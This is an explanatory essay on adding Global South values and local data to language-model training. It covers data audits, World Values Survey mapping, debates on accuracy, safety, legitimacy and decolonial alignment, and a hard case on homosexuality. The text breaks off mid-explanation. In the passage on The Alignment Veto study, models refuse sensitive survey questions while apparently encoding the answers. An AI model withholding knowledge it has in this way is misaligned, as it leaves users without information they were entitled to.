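# Representing Global South values and local data in AI training datasets

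## What AI models learn values from, and who is missing

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write from enormous amounts of text. Developers then adjust the models' behaviour with a much smaller set of sample answers and human judgements. All of this material carries values, meaning views about what people ought to do or prefer, and most of it comes from a few rich countries. Researchers, governments and companies have responded with projects to add values and local data from the Global South, a loose and disputed label for most of Africa, Latin America, Asia and Oceania. Local data means text, speech or judgements that people in a place produce themselves, rather than translations or material that others produce for them.

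Most of humanity lives in the Global South, and people there disagree with their neighbours as well as with foreigners, so more data does not by itself ensure that their values are represented. A dataset that records a single "Nigerian" or "Muslim" answer to a moral question may replace an American distortion with a new one.

### How a reply takes shape

Suppose a user whose parent has died types "I'm struggling with a loss". One reply might offer sympathy, say that grief takes time, and suggest talking to a friend or a counsellor. Another might offer a prayer, say that the parent is with God, and suggest visiting an imam or a pastor. Either reply could comfort one person and upset another. At each stage of training, a developer can make the model more likely to give one reply or the other, often without noticing.

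Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, and after each attempt the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. Nobody teaches the model how to console people at this stage, so its response to a bereavement depends on the text it was trained on. If pages that mention a bereavement mostly continue in the language of counselling websites, the model will tend to continue that way too. Condolence threads in Urdu or church notices from Accra would make prayer more likely. It also matters who wrote the text. Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* that the text available on under-represented groups is often written about them by other people. A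 model may therefore reproduce an outsider's idea of how an Andean family mourns.

A pretrained model only continues text, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset that changes how it behaves. They usually begin with examples that pair a request with a good reply. The people who write these examples follow a developer's instructions. If they are told to stay neutral on religion, their reply in the grief case will leave God out, which seems neutral mainly to readers who did not expect God to come up. Other models now write many of the examples. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), an audit of public training datasets, found that the volume of machine-generated text was less than 0.1 percent of the volume of encyclopedia text in 2020 and 10 percent in 2024, and that OpenAI's models were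 the most common generators. A team in Jakarta that uses an American model to write its examples can import that model's way of consoling people along with its grammar.

The next source is preference data, which developers collect by having people called raters compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices, then train the chatbot to score well with that model. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot on the pairs directly. If six in ten raters prefer a reply that suggests counselling and four prefer one that suggests prayer, neither method guarantees that prayer will appear in 40 percent of the chatbot's replies. A strongly trained model may give the majority's version nearly every time.

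Some evidence suggests a tilt at this stage. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared five OpenAI models from 2020 to 2024 and found GPT-3.5-turbo markedly more secular than GPT-3. OpenAI had added human feedback between the two, and the researchers suspect that the raters' own culture contributed to the shift. GPT-4 moved back towards the world average, perhaps because OpenAI added rule-based rewards. The researchers call both explanations speculative, which is reasonable because OpenAI had disclosed little about how it trained the later models.

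Finally, raters label content as harmful or acceptable, and developers use the labels to build filters that remove text before training or block replies afterwards. One rater might flag "it was God's plan" as dismissive of grief, or an offer to pray as proselytising. Another might object to a reply that treats death as the end of a person. Preferences make some replies more likely than others, but a filter can remove a reply entirely without the user knowing it was possible.

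### Language, facts and values

A company that claims its chatbot "works in Kenya" could mean that the chatbot writes good Swahili, describes Kenyan funeral customs correctly, or gives advice similar to what Kenyans think a decent person should say to the bereaved. Evidence that it does one of these is poor evidence that it does the others.

Language gaps are the easiest to test, and they are large. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that models are on average about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French, across tasks that include language understanding, mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge questions. Differences in dialect can also reduce accuracy. In one experiment that the World Bank describes, replacing a single key term in a formal Arabic sentence with its Egyptian equivalent lowered a leading model's accuracy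 from 94 percent to about 65 percent.

Cultural facts are different from values. A model may correctly state that many Muslim families in Indonesia gather for prayers on the seventh and fortieth days after a death, but its advice could still treat the gathering as a duty, a comfort or an expense. The fact also doesn't show what a particular mourner believes.

Fluency in a language also does not give a model the values of the people who speak it. Tao and colleagues cite tests across 14 countries and languages in which asking questions in the local language did not align models' answers with national surveys. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) cites earlier work in which models trained only on Arabic still defaulted to Western cultural framing when prompted in Arabic. Speakers of one language rarely share one set of values, and Spanish and Arabic are each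 spoken in many countries whose people answer moral questions differently. A Nigerian who writes to a chatbot in English faces no language barrier, but the World Bank notes that English training data still overrepresents the norms and assumptions of the people who produced it.

### Who makes the data

The word "representation" can also mean several things. It can mean that a group is present in the data, in which case a single Quechua dataset is enough to represent Quechua speakers. It can mean that a group's share of the data roughly matches its share of the population. Or it can mean that the group has a say over what data others collect, how they label it and who may use it.

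The easiest way to include people from the Global South in AI development is as data sources or labellers. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021) argues that this kind of inclusion leaves power where it was. One of its examples is Samasource, a company that hired labellers in poorer countries. Workers earned around $8 a day, while the company made $19 million in 2019. A labeller in Nairobi can contribute to a dataset while applying a definition of harm written by a client in California.

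In the most thorough attempt to measure the gap, Longpre and colleagues traced 3,916 public text, speech and video datasets from 1990 to 2024 to the 659 organisations that released them, in 67 countries. They recorded where each organisation has its headquarters, then added up the tokens of text and the hours of speech and video. Organisations in Africa and South America, home to about a quarter of the world's people, account for less than 0.2 percent of the total in each medium. North American and European organisations account for 93 percent of text tokens, 61 percent of speech hours and 60 percent of video hours.

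The auditors tracked the trend with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (every country contributes equally) to 1 (one country contributes everything). It is 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. The number of countries with at least one dataset has risen every year, but none of the three coefficients has changed significantly since 2013. The languages in the data show much the same pattern, except that text became somewhat more evenly spread across language families, largely because of a few big multilingual projects.

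The audit supports only limited conclusions. It classifies datasets by where their makers are based, so a collection of Yoruba speech from an American university counts as American. It is therefore better evidence of who decides what goes into the data than of whose words the data contains. The continental totals do not match the Global South, since Asia's share includes Japan as well as India and Saudi Arabia. Asian organisations account for 39 percent of all speech hours, mostly through one dataset. The audit excludes private datasets, which may be more or less varied. Its text portion covers only datasets for fine-tuning and preference training, so Peters and colleagues go too far in citing the 0.2 percent figure as evidence about pretraining data.

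Language is the better guide for the web text used in pretraining. In its August 2026 report, the World Bank used February 2026 statistics from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers draw on, and found that English accounts for 42.6 percent of the addresses. Russian follows at 6.2 percent, then German, Japanese and Chinese, while African languages together make up a very small share. The number of speakers explains little of this ranking. Catalan, Finnish and Swedish count as well-resourced languages because institutions have digitised so much material in them. Hausa, Swahili and Zulu do not, although they have far more speakers.

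In the same report, English accounts for 61.1 percent of the training datasets on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and data, but this counts only the ten large languages in the report's chart. The raw shares added up to more than 100 percent, presumably because one dataset can cover several languages, so the Bank rescaled them to make the ten languages total 100 percent. None of the ten is native to sub-Saharan Africa, and Arabic, at 2.4 percent, is below French, at 13.9 percent.

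### The World Values Survey and its map

Counts of tokens and web addresses show whose data is scarce, but not what those people value. To study that, most researchers use the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. Each national team finds its own funding and interviews a representative sample, a group whose make-up matches the country's population on stated characteristics. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey*, the interviews take place face to face, in dictatorships as well as democracies, and the questionnaire has about 250 questions. Teams repeat the survey every few years in what the organisers call waves. Tao and colleagues say it covers 120 countries and territories with over 90 percent of the world's population.

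Two political scientists, Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, condensed the results into a chart, the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places each country on two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top and mostly concerns the authority of religion. The horizontal one runs from survival values on the left, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values on the right, which stress individual autonomy. Only ten items from the questionnaire determine a country's position. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts them by axis in roughly this way:

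| Axis | Answers that move a country towards the first-named end |
|---|---|
| Survival (left) to self-expression (right) | Security matters more than having a voice; I am not very happy; homosexuality is never justifiable; I would not sign a petition; one should be careful about trusting people |
| Traditional (bottom) to secular-rational (top) | God is very important in my life; abortion is never justifiable; I am very proud of my nationality; more respect for authority would be good; children should learn obedience and faith before independence and determination |

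Tao and colleagues set out the calculation. They first put all ten answers on a common scale. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the weighted sum of the answers along which respondents differ most, followed by a second sum that is uncorrelated with the first. A rotation lines the two up with the clusters of questions in the table. Each respondent now has two scores, PC1 and PC2, which become coordinates:

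x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position comes from averaging its respondents' coordinates within each survey year, then averaging the yearly results. The published maps add hand-drawn coloured zones such as "African-Islamic" and "Confucian". The Institute for Futures Studies warns that the maps are approximate.

The two axes summarise countries much better than they summarise people. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes Inglehart's figure that they explain 71 percent of the variation among societies. When Tao and colleagues ran the analysis on individual respondents, the axes explained 39 percent. Much of the difference comes from averaging, which largely cancels out disagreements within each country before countries are compared. Each dot on the map is a national mean and does not show the spread of views within that country.

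The axes divide the map into four quadrants. In the lower left, respondents on average give great weight to religion and authority and put security first. Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New World Values Survey* (2023), which covers the current map of 111 societies, lists Egypt, Morocco and Qatar there. Sweden, Denmark and Norway are in the opposite corner, where people are secular and value self-expression. The upper left combines weak religious authority with a strong concern for security and low trust, a pattern common in formerly communist countries such as Russia. In the lower right, people value faith in God and national pride but also personal freedom and participation, and much of Latin America is in or near this quadrant. The Global South therefore spans more than one quadrant, and a correction that simply made a model "more traditional" would suit some of its countries and misrepresent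 others.

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes countries moving from lower left to upper right as they grow richer and better educated, and calls this an "emancipatory moral progression". That is a judgement about which values are better, and it implies that Egypt is at an earlier stage of the same progression as Sweden. Researchers can use the map's coordinates without accepting that judgement.

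The map also leaves out some of the countries one might most want to include. Tao and colleagues had to drop Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, all Muslim-majority countries, because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there. Nguyen and Ahmad required complete data for every item, which left them with 88 countries.

To place a model on the map, researchers ask it the ten questions and run its answers through the same formula. Nguyen and Ahmad did this with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten were all in the self-expressive half, which is consistent with other studies that find models lean secular and self-expressive. The general direction is more reliable than the exact coordinates, because changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, which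 is comparable to the distance between countries.

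## Whether to add local values: the arguments and the objections

A model's position on the Inglehart-Welzel map shows how far its answers are from those of the average Egyptian or Swede, but not whether that distance is a fault. Calling it a fault requires a reason why a chatbot's answers should resemble its users' views. Advocates of local data have offered four reasons: imported norms lead to bad advice, those norms let harmful content through, the people affected deserve a say, and imposing a single morality continues colonial rule in another form. These reasons support different remedies, and an objection that refutes one may not refute another.

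### Accuracy

People ask chatbots about family, work, illness and faith. Good advice on these subjects depends on the norms of the people around the user, and most of the norms in a model's training data come from elsewhere. If both claims are true, many users will get bad advice until developers add local material.

One developer who builds language tools for Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin speakers in Nigeria says that what models learn about mental distress from Western data is often wrong for West Africa. A woman in Ibadan might write that she cannot sleep and that her in-laws blame a spiritual attack. Advice to find a therapist and set firm boundaries with her relatives might suit a reader in Boston. But if she lives in her in-laws' house and no therapist practises nearby, the advice is of little use, and she could lose the people she depends on if she follows it.

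Complaints of this kind are common. For *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of the 385 whose responses fitted their classification, 51.9 percent reported cultural or linguistic trouble, 43.1 percent reported trouble with connections, data costs or devices, and 33.8 percent reported unreliable or locally irrelevant answers. The first category includes misheard accents and mishandled mixtures of languages as well as Western social assumptions, so the 51.9 percent figure is weak evidence about values alone. A questionnaire in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) covered values more directly. Most respondents expected to use models more readily for value-laden matters if the models fitted their culture's values better.

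Even so, a population's values are a poor guide to the advice its members want. A Nigerian who thinks divorce is wrong may still want a chatbot to explain how to get one. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) argues that standard surveys are imperfect proxies because people want different things from different systems, and their views about medical AI may not apply to military AI. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) questions the related assumption that a system which matches people's preferences also matches their values.

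The accuracy argument therefore supports teaching a model about local values, but not training it to adopt them. To help the woman in Ibadan, a model has to predict how her in-laws will react if she sees a doctor and what a pastor or traditional healer is likely to tell her, but it doesn't have to agree with any of them.

Some participants in online debates about alignment reply that models already have this knowledge, because pretraining covers nearly every worldview that developers have not filtered out. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. The researchers asked 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused a sensitive question, they examined the probabilities it had assigned to the permitted answers just as it began to reply. On average, these were slightly closer to the national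 survey results than the answers that models gave freely to sensitive questions. The models had apparently learned local opinion from text, and later training had taught them to withhold it. But on gender equality, the models answered readily and their answers diverged from the surveys. The researchers expect that only regional training data will change that.

Drawing out the knowledge is also difficult. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the language of a prompt can steer a model significantly towards one country's opinions. But Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found that a model's moral judgements varied with the language in ways that did not reproduce the moral differences between countries. In the tests by Zahraei and colleagues, nearly every model matched local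 opinion less well in Arabic, Persian or Turkish than in English. The pretraining objection thus holds for some topics, where developers need to change later training more than they need new text. It is least convincing for communities that have published little online, since models have little of their text to learn from.

### Safety

Chinasa Okolo, who has written on AI policy for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues that what counts as dangerous depends partly on language and setting, but developers define and test for harm with Western concepts and mostly English benchmarks. A system can therefore pass every test and still do damage in places the tests ignored. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, notes that widely used benchmarks rely on knowledge of American law, politics and culture, and recommends that governments and companies fund tests and safety research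 in the countries concerned.

How strongly models defend human rights varies with the language of the prompt. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, in normal times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. They translated the scenarios into seven other languages and presented them to eleven models. GPT-4.1, itself one of the eleven, scored the replies from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it). Most models' replies were markedly more accepting of restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 had the widest spread, from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi.

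The experiment provides no evidence that the Hindi scores reflect local values, such as greater trust in the state among Hindi speakers, because the researchers did not compare the models with Hindi speakers. They also used machine translation in both directions, which may account for some of the gap, and several of the models are now old. The result is still enough to support the safety argument that a developer who tests a model in English cannot assume that Hindi users get the same protection.

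The argument for local values becomes riskier when people disagree about what counts as harm. Local raters can tell a developer that an innocent-looking Amharic phrase is a call to attack a neighbouring group, or that a popular herbal remedy damages the liver. But a government could use the same premise, that harm depends on place, to have criticism of the president or the official religion labelled as harmful. The best reply is to separate detecting a harm from defining it. Almost everyone already counts incitement and poisoning as harms, and local people are better at spotting them. But people disagree about whether blasphemy should count as a harm at all, and local knowledge alone can't settle that.

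### Legitimacy

A third argument for local values is that people should have a say in how others exercise power over them, however good a chatbot's answers are. Companies that set the rules for a widely used chatbot have power over its users, and most users in the Global South have no say in those rules. Two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, told a United Nations meeting that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" (*Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). They point out that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity. Their complaint is mainly about labour, minerals and infrastructure, but the same reasoning applies to the rules a chatbot follows when it talks about marriage or God.

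The conclusion is about how the rules are chosen. A fair process in Jakarta might produce the same rules that a company in San Francisco had already written, and it would still matter that Indonesians had chosen them. Hiring Indonesian raters is not enough if the company still writes their instructions.

It is also unclear who "the people affected" are. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a LessWrong forum post, points out that even a household robot has to serve parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with dementia, who want different things. Serving a whole society is harder still. One commenter on the post proposed that an AI should obey the relevant human authority within the limits of international human rights law. Another suggested that it infer default values from the world's constitutions and laws and then follow local customs, but conceded that the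 Nazis passed laws too. Both proposals leave much of the decision to governments, which is a poor substitute for giving people a say in countries where the government silences them. A third commenter worried that a company reviewer would find a sound result "too western" and override it with a personal guess about what non-Western people want. That worry seems realistic and is a good reason to ask non-Western people themselves.

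Asking them may not be enough either. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), by the research group MINT, summarises an article by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov on crowdsourcing, human feedback and "constitutions", the written principles that some developers train models to follow. Schuster and Kilov argue that where reasonable people disagree about morality, none of these methods gives good enough grounds for thinking a controversial output correct, or the political authority to impose it. If they are right, a more diverse pool of raters would make the process fairer but would not give anyone the authority to settle the dispute for everyone else.

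The best-known objection to local values is that majorities may want things that harm minorities. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) gives an example from the World Values Survey. Asked whether a man is justified in beating his wife, 91 percent of New Zealanders chose "never", compared with 23 percent of people in Tajikistan. A model that reproduced the Tajik answers would often treat wife-beating as defensible.

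These researchers also tried to measure the danger. WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic. They gave five models questions from the World Values Survey and had three models judge whether each answer conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or with a regional charter. Their headline finding is that the models least aligned with WEIRD countries, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to give answers that violated human rights. The full results, in percent of answers judged to be violations, are less clear:

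| Charter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Arab Charter | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 12.3 |
| African Charter | 15.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 15.6 | 15.2 |

The gap under the Universal Declaration reaches 2 to 4 points only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD of the five models, did about as well as Qwen, and it did worse than both of the less Western models under the ASEAN declaration. Two of the three judges were BLOOM and Qwen, which were also among the models being judged. The study compared only five models, which differ in many ways besides culture, so it cannot show that cultural breadth causes violations. The Tajik example is better evidence for the objection than the statistics.

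This objection doesn't show that people in Tajikistan should have no say. Democracies let majorities decide many things but not everything, and developers could do the same. Tajik women are also local people, so a process meant to represent local people fails if it consults only the men who answer for them. The legitimacy argument withstands the objection if it includes limits on what majorities can decide. The two civil society networks evidently want such limits, since they ask for "rights-based development".

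A more philosophical objection applies to any attempt to treat data on people's values as instructions. *The Specification Trap* (2025) starts from David Hume's observation that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be done. Suppose a rater in Cairo prefers the reply that tells a daughter to obey her father. She may think obedience is right, expect her employer to think so, or just find the other reply badly written. The recorded preference is the same in each case, and even if her motive were known, her approval would not make obedience right. One can assume a moral framework and use the data to fill in its details, but any conclusion about what is right then depends on that assumption.

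This objection is correct, and it applies equally to the American ratings that developers already use. It is a reason to state the missing premise, for instance that a model should not impose a contested view on people who reasonably reject it. Models can also, to some degree, separate predicting what people would do from deciding what to do themselves. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found that models' own decisions differed consistently from their predictions of what people would do, and that loyalty was more prominent in the predictions. A developer can therefore improve a model's knowledge of how Egyptians behave without telling it to decide as they do.

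### The decolonial case

Besides more people and better knowledge, decolonial writers want AI to include moral traditions that the present system leaves out. Mohamed, Png and Isaac, two of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, start *Decolonial AI* (2020) from "coloniality", the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They describe technology companies as metropoles, centres that impose their norms on a periphery. They distinguish three ways to decolonise knowledge. The first rejects imitation of the West and puts local thought at the centre, the second keeps existing knowledge and makes real room for alternatives, and the third examines science from the position of the people it has marginalised. Most projects that add local data to an existing model take the second approach. They also recommend "reverse tutelage", in which the centre learns from the periphery, and warn against reducing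 everything to "the West and the rest".

In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Kush Varshney (2023), a researcher at IBM, applies these ideas to alignment. Varshney argues, roughly, that colonial powers suppressed the moral traditions of the people they ruled and presented their own as universal reason. Model providers, in Varshney's account, now write general rules of conduct, mostly from Western moral philosophy, and apply them everywhere. Treating one tradition as universally correct and pushing the others aside would then repeat the colonial pattern, whatever the provider intends. Varshney concludes that alignment should be open to other traditions, including those that do not express morality as rules.

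His alternative draws on Hindu thought, which distinguishes *sādhāraṇa-dharma*, duties common to everyone, from *viśeṣa-dharma*, duties that depend on a person's situation. Truthfulness is a common duty, but a doctor may lie to spare a patient a dangerous shock. Non-violence is another, but a soldier may kill in battle. Hindu tradition mostly teaches such distinctions through epics, painting and dance, and only rarely through commandments. Varshney sets four requirements for decolonial alignment:

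- Application developers can adapt the model to the values of their users and to local regulation.
- Values that depend on context come from the communities that will use the model.
- Communities can express values in forms other than commands.
- The methods are cheap enough for those communities to use.

To meet them, he proposes a public library of small add-ons to a model's weights, each trained on one community's values. A controlling program would learn which add-ons to apply to each request. Parts of this already work. Jacaranda Health, for example, trained Meta's open Llama 2 model further on 322 million tokens of Swahili for use in East Africa. Because others can retrain open models in this way, the complaint that providers lock in their values applies mainly to closed models. Nobody has yet worked out how to turn an epic or a dance into training data without first rewriting it as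 instructions.

The historical premise is sound, and the point about rules is the most original part of the case. A team that asks a thousand Indian raters to apply a written policy still leaves out much of Indian ethics. The weak point is relativism, the view that right and wrong hold only within a culture. If every norm is local, the norm against imposing one's values is local too, and a colonial power could defend conquest as its own particular duty. Varshney anticipates the objection that his approach would leave models with too little sense of right and wrong, and replies that decoloniality means dismantling such "paternalistic" arguments. That reply doesn't resolve the problem for a Dalit, a member of the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy, who asks a chatbot about her duties. Varshney says particular duties depend partly on station and family, which is how caste has always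 assigned them.

He acknowledges this problem. He reports the criticism that idyllic accounts of Hinduism do Dalits a disservice, notes that Hindu nationalists have borrowed decolonial language to justify attacks on Muslims, and cites writers who hold that caste can be separated from the tradition. Separating them requires a standard for deciding what to keep. That standard need not be Western, because Indians have challenged caste too. B. R. Ambedkar, for example, championed Dalit rights and wrote critical readings of Hindu scripture.

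Scholars disagree about whether human rights can supply the standard. Varshney regards the Universal Declaration, which Anthropic drew on for the constitution of its model Claude, as another universal code with colonial roots. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) reports the related criticism that some cultures put the community before the individual and give individual rights less weight. He thinks cultural difference is no excuse for giving up on common ground. He favours ethical pluralism, in which people share some core values, interpret them differently and work out the rest through dialogue. On this view, human rights are part of the common ground but not all of it. Pluralism fits *viśeṣa-dharma* better than relativism does, since the Hindu scheme includes common duties as well as particular ones. Pluralism also explains how African,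 Arab and Southeast Asian governments could write charters that differ in emphasis and still share a core with the Universal Declaration.

Coeckelbergh admits that pluralism has a practical weakness, because dialogue needs willing participants and nationalist governments often prefer sovereign control over data and their own cultural norms. A library of national add-ons could suit those governments. Two neighbours of different religions might get different moral advice from the same chatbot and never discover it, and an add-on trained on an old survey could keep reflecting a custom that young people are abandoning. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) gives some support to the second worry. It tests models on estimating how adults in a given country and year answered survey questions, and, as its title indicates, they capture differences between countries better than change over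 time.

But a uniform model also locks in customs, because it applies those of the people who trained it to everyone until the next version. Lock-in is therefore a reason to date local data and keep it updated, not to leave it out. The worry about division is harder to dismiss, and it applies most strongly to models that infer a user's group and adjust their moral verdicts without the user's knowledge.

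### A hard case

Suppose a nineteen-year-old man asks a chatbot "Is it wrong to be gay?" without saying why he wants to know. He is in a country where most World Values Survey respondents say homosexuality is never justifiable.

A developer who applies the same rule everywhere would have the model answer no, as it would in Stockholm. If the young man is gay, this may be the first kind thing he has read on the subject. But the Universal Declaration does not mention sexual orientation, so the developer has to defend the rule using its general articles on equality and privacy, and many governments reject that reading. The answer may also not suit his circumstances. If the law punishes sex between men and his brothers read his phone, reassurance alone could encourage him to confide in the wrong person.

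A developer who followed the local majority would have the model answer yes. That answer would match the survey average best, but it has little else in its favour. The average measures what people think, which does not settle whether they are right. A respondent who chooses "never justifiable" in an interview also has not asked for a chatbot to repeat that view to a frightened teenager. Gay people in the country are locals too, and they have the same claim to a say as their neighbours.

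A third reply would describe the disagreement. The model could tell him that most people in his country disapprove, usually on religious grounds, that some believers and many people elsewhere see nothing wrong in it, and why each side thinks as it does. It could also explain what the law says and how to find someone safe to talk to. Of the three replies, only this one depends heavily on good local data, and current models may be poorly equipped to give it. In the Middle Eastern and North African tests, Zahraei and colleagues found that models refused questions on LGBTQ+ topics more than any others, even though they often appeared to encode local opinion. Asking the models how an average person in the country would respond revealed some of that opinion.

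Describing local views without taking a side also has drawbacks. A reply that sets out both sides of whether gay people are acceptable can hurt a gay user, and it may seem cowardly to a user who wanted an answer. Some requests also call for a refusal instead. If a father asks how to beat the homosexuality out of his son, or a policeman asks for help identifying gay men from their messages, the model should refuse, however many people in the country would approve.

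The descriptive reply with that limit is the best of the three for the young man's own question, but it leaves open whether the model should also give its own verdict. People who see homosexuality as a matter of sexual ethics, like divorce, will regard a neutral description as respectful, while those who see it as a matter of equal standing will find such neutrality as offensive as a balanced account of whether women are inferior to men. More data on local opinion will not resolve this disagreement about whether homosexuality is a matter of sexual ethics or equal standing.

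### Facts, manners, contested questions and rights

The arguments are stronger for some kinds of question than for others, so "add local values" is too broad an instruction. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* makes a useful start by separating value judgements from cultural knowledge, conventions and communication styles, but the hard case shows that value judgements need to be divided further.

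| Kind of question | Example | Case for following local sources |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | What does the law say about inheritance? What do most people here think of divorce? | Very strong |
| Manners | How should I address my father-in-law? Should a condolence message mention God? | Strong as a default that the user can change |
| Contested moral questions | Is it wrong to drink, or to live together before marriage? | Strong for including local arguments and minority views, weak for adopting the majority's verdict |
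| Basic rights | May a husband beat his wife? | Weak for changing the answer, strong for knowing where she can get help |

Accuracy and safety are sufficient reasons to add local facts, and neither relativism nor human rights is a problem here, because reporting a belief does not mean endorsing it. Manners are similar, since an outsider can easily get them wrong and usually loses nothing by following local practice. The legitimacy and decolonial arguments matter most for contested moral questions, where they support including a wider range of reasons and people, but they do not show that the majority is right. On basic rights, the objection from minorities prevails, though local people should still help decide what a right requires in practice, as the people who drafted the regional charters did.

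People disagree about the boundaries between these kinds. Some families see whether a woman should ask her husband's permission to travel as a question of good manners, while others, often on the same street, see it as a question of basic liberty. Whoever sorts such questions into categories therefore makes much of the moral decision before any rater sees an example.

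## Choosing whose values to record: the differences inside regions and countries

A developer who decides that a question calls for local views still has to choose which locals to ask. Suppose a team is building a family-planning chatbot for African users and wants to know whether people think a woman should decide for herself how many children to have. It pays 200 people in Lagos to answer and files the results under "African values". By using that label, the team assumes that Nigerians think like Malians. If it used "Nigerian values", it would assume that people in Lagos think like people in Kano; with "Muslim values", that Nigerian Muslims think like Senegalese ones; and with "Yoruba values", that Yoruba speakers agree with each other. Even if it used "Yoruba Muslim women in Lagos", it would be treating those women as interchangeable.

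The homogeneity problem is the error of treating a region, country or religion as if its members shared one set of values. Narrower labels reduce the error but don't remove it, and each new label costs money because it needs its own respondents. Dataset builders therefore need to find the divisions that matter most for a particular use.

### The trouble with "Global South"

"Global South" is the broadest and vaguest label in the field. The American activist Carl Oglesby used it in 1969 in an article against the Vietnam War, and it became prominent in the 1980s, when the German politician Willy Brandt drew a line between rich and poor countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, notes that the Global South's supposed members include Barbados, Bhutan, Pakistan and Peru, and doubts that so broad a category is very useful for analysis.

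The fullest study of how AI specialists use the term is by Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?* They interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners who work on AI ethics and global politics. Some defined the Global South by geography, some by income and some by colonial history. From the interviews, the researchers identified four ways in which the term misleads:

- It lumps together countries with very different power and technology. A South African interviewee said that China builds internet cables in Africa and sets the terms, while reminding Africans that it is "one of you".
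- It serves as shorthand for being behind in AI and its regulation. A moderator asked an Ethiopian panellist about AI rules "in Africa", as if more than 50 countries had one policy.
- It suggests that people there do not understand technology. After police facial recognition led to unlawful arrests at a New Year celebration in Copacabana, a Brazilian interviewee recalled, the media blamed the local police for using it badly and not the technology itself.
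- It implies that influence runs one way, from inventors in rich countries to customers in poor ones.

The first of these is the homogeneity problem, but the others can also distort a dataset. For example, a team that pictures its users as poor and new to technology may collect thousands of questions about crops and malaria and none about tax, heartbreak or philosophy.

Even so, Radiya-Dixit and Christin found the term "Global South" in the public writing of 18 of their 20 interviewees, and only two of those 18 used it in openly critical ways. A Latin American researcher explained that reviewers expect her to present a study of her own country as a contribution to knowledge about the Global South, while Americans don't have to mention that their studies are about America. Funders create similar pressure. The term can also draw attention to a shared colonial history and help people claim money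 or a seat in negotiations.

A few interviewees preferred "Majority World", which describes people by their numbers rather than by what they lack. But it covers much the same countries, so it homogenises them just as easily. A South African interviewee said that the people who use the term are mostly scholars who have moved to the North. Radiya-Dixit and Christin expect any replacement for "Global South" to pick up the old stereotypes in time, a process that linguists call the euphemism treadmill. In a policy brief, *Moving Beyond the Term “Global South” in AI Ethics and Policy*, they recommend naming the region, country or community instead.

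That is good advice for anyone labelling data, but the study is weak evidence of how common these opinions are. The interviewees all spoke English, 15 of the 20 had doctorates, and the researchers found them through LinkedIn, conferences and personal contacts. One interviewee, a Black Brazilian, also gave a reason to doubt that naming the country is enough. He said that Black Brazilians are often closer in experience to lower-caste Indians than to the white elite of São Paulo.

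### How much disagreement lies between countries

Survey researchers can quantify that doubt by splitting the variance in people's answers, which measures how widely the answers spread around their average. For example, 40 percent of people might accept a statement in one country and 60 percent in another of equal size. If each agreement counts as 1 and each disagreement as 0, the variance in a group where a share p agrees is p × (1 − p).

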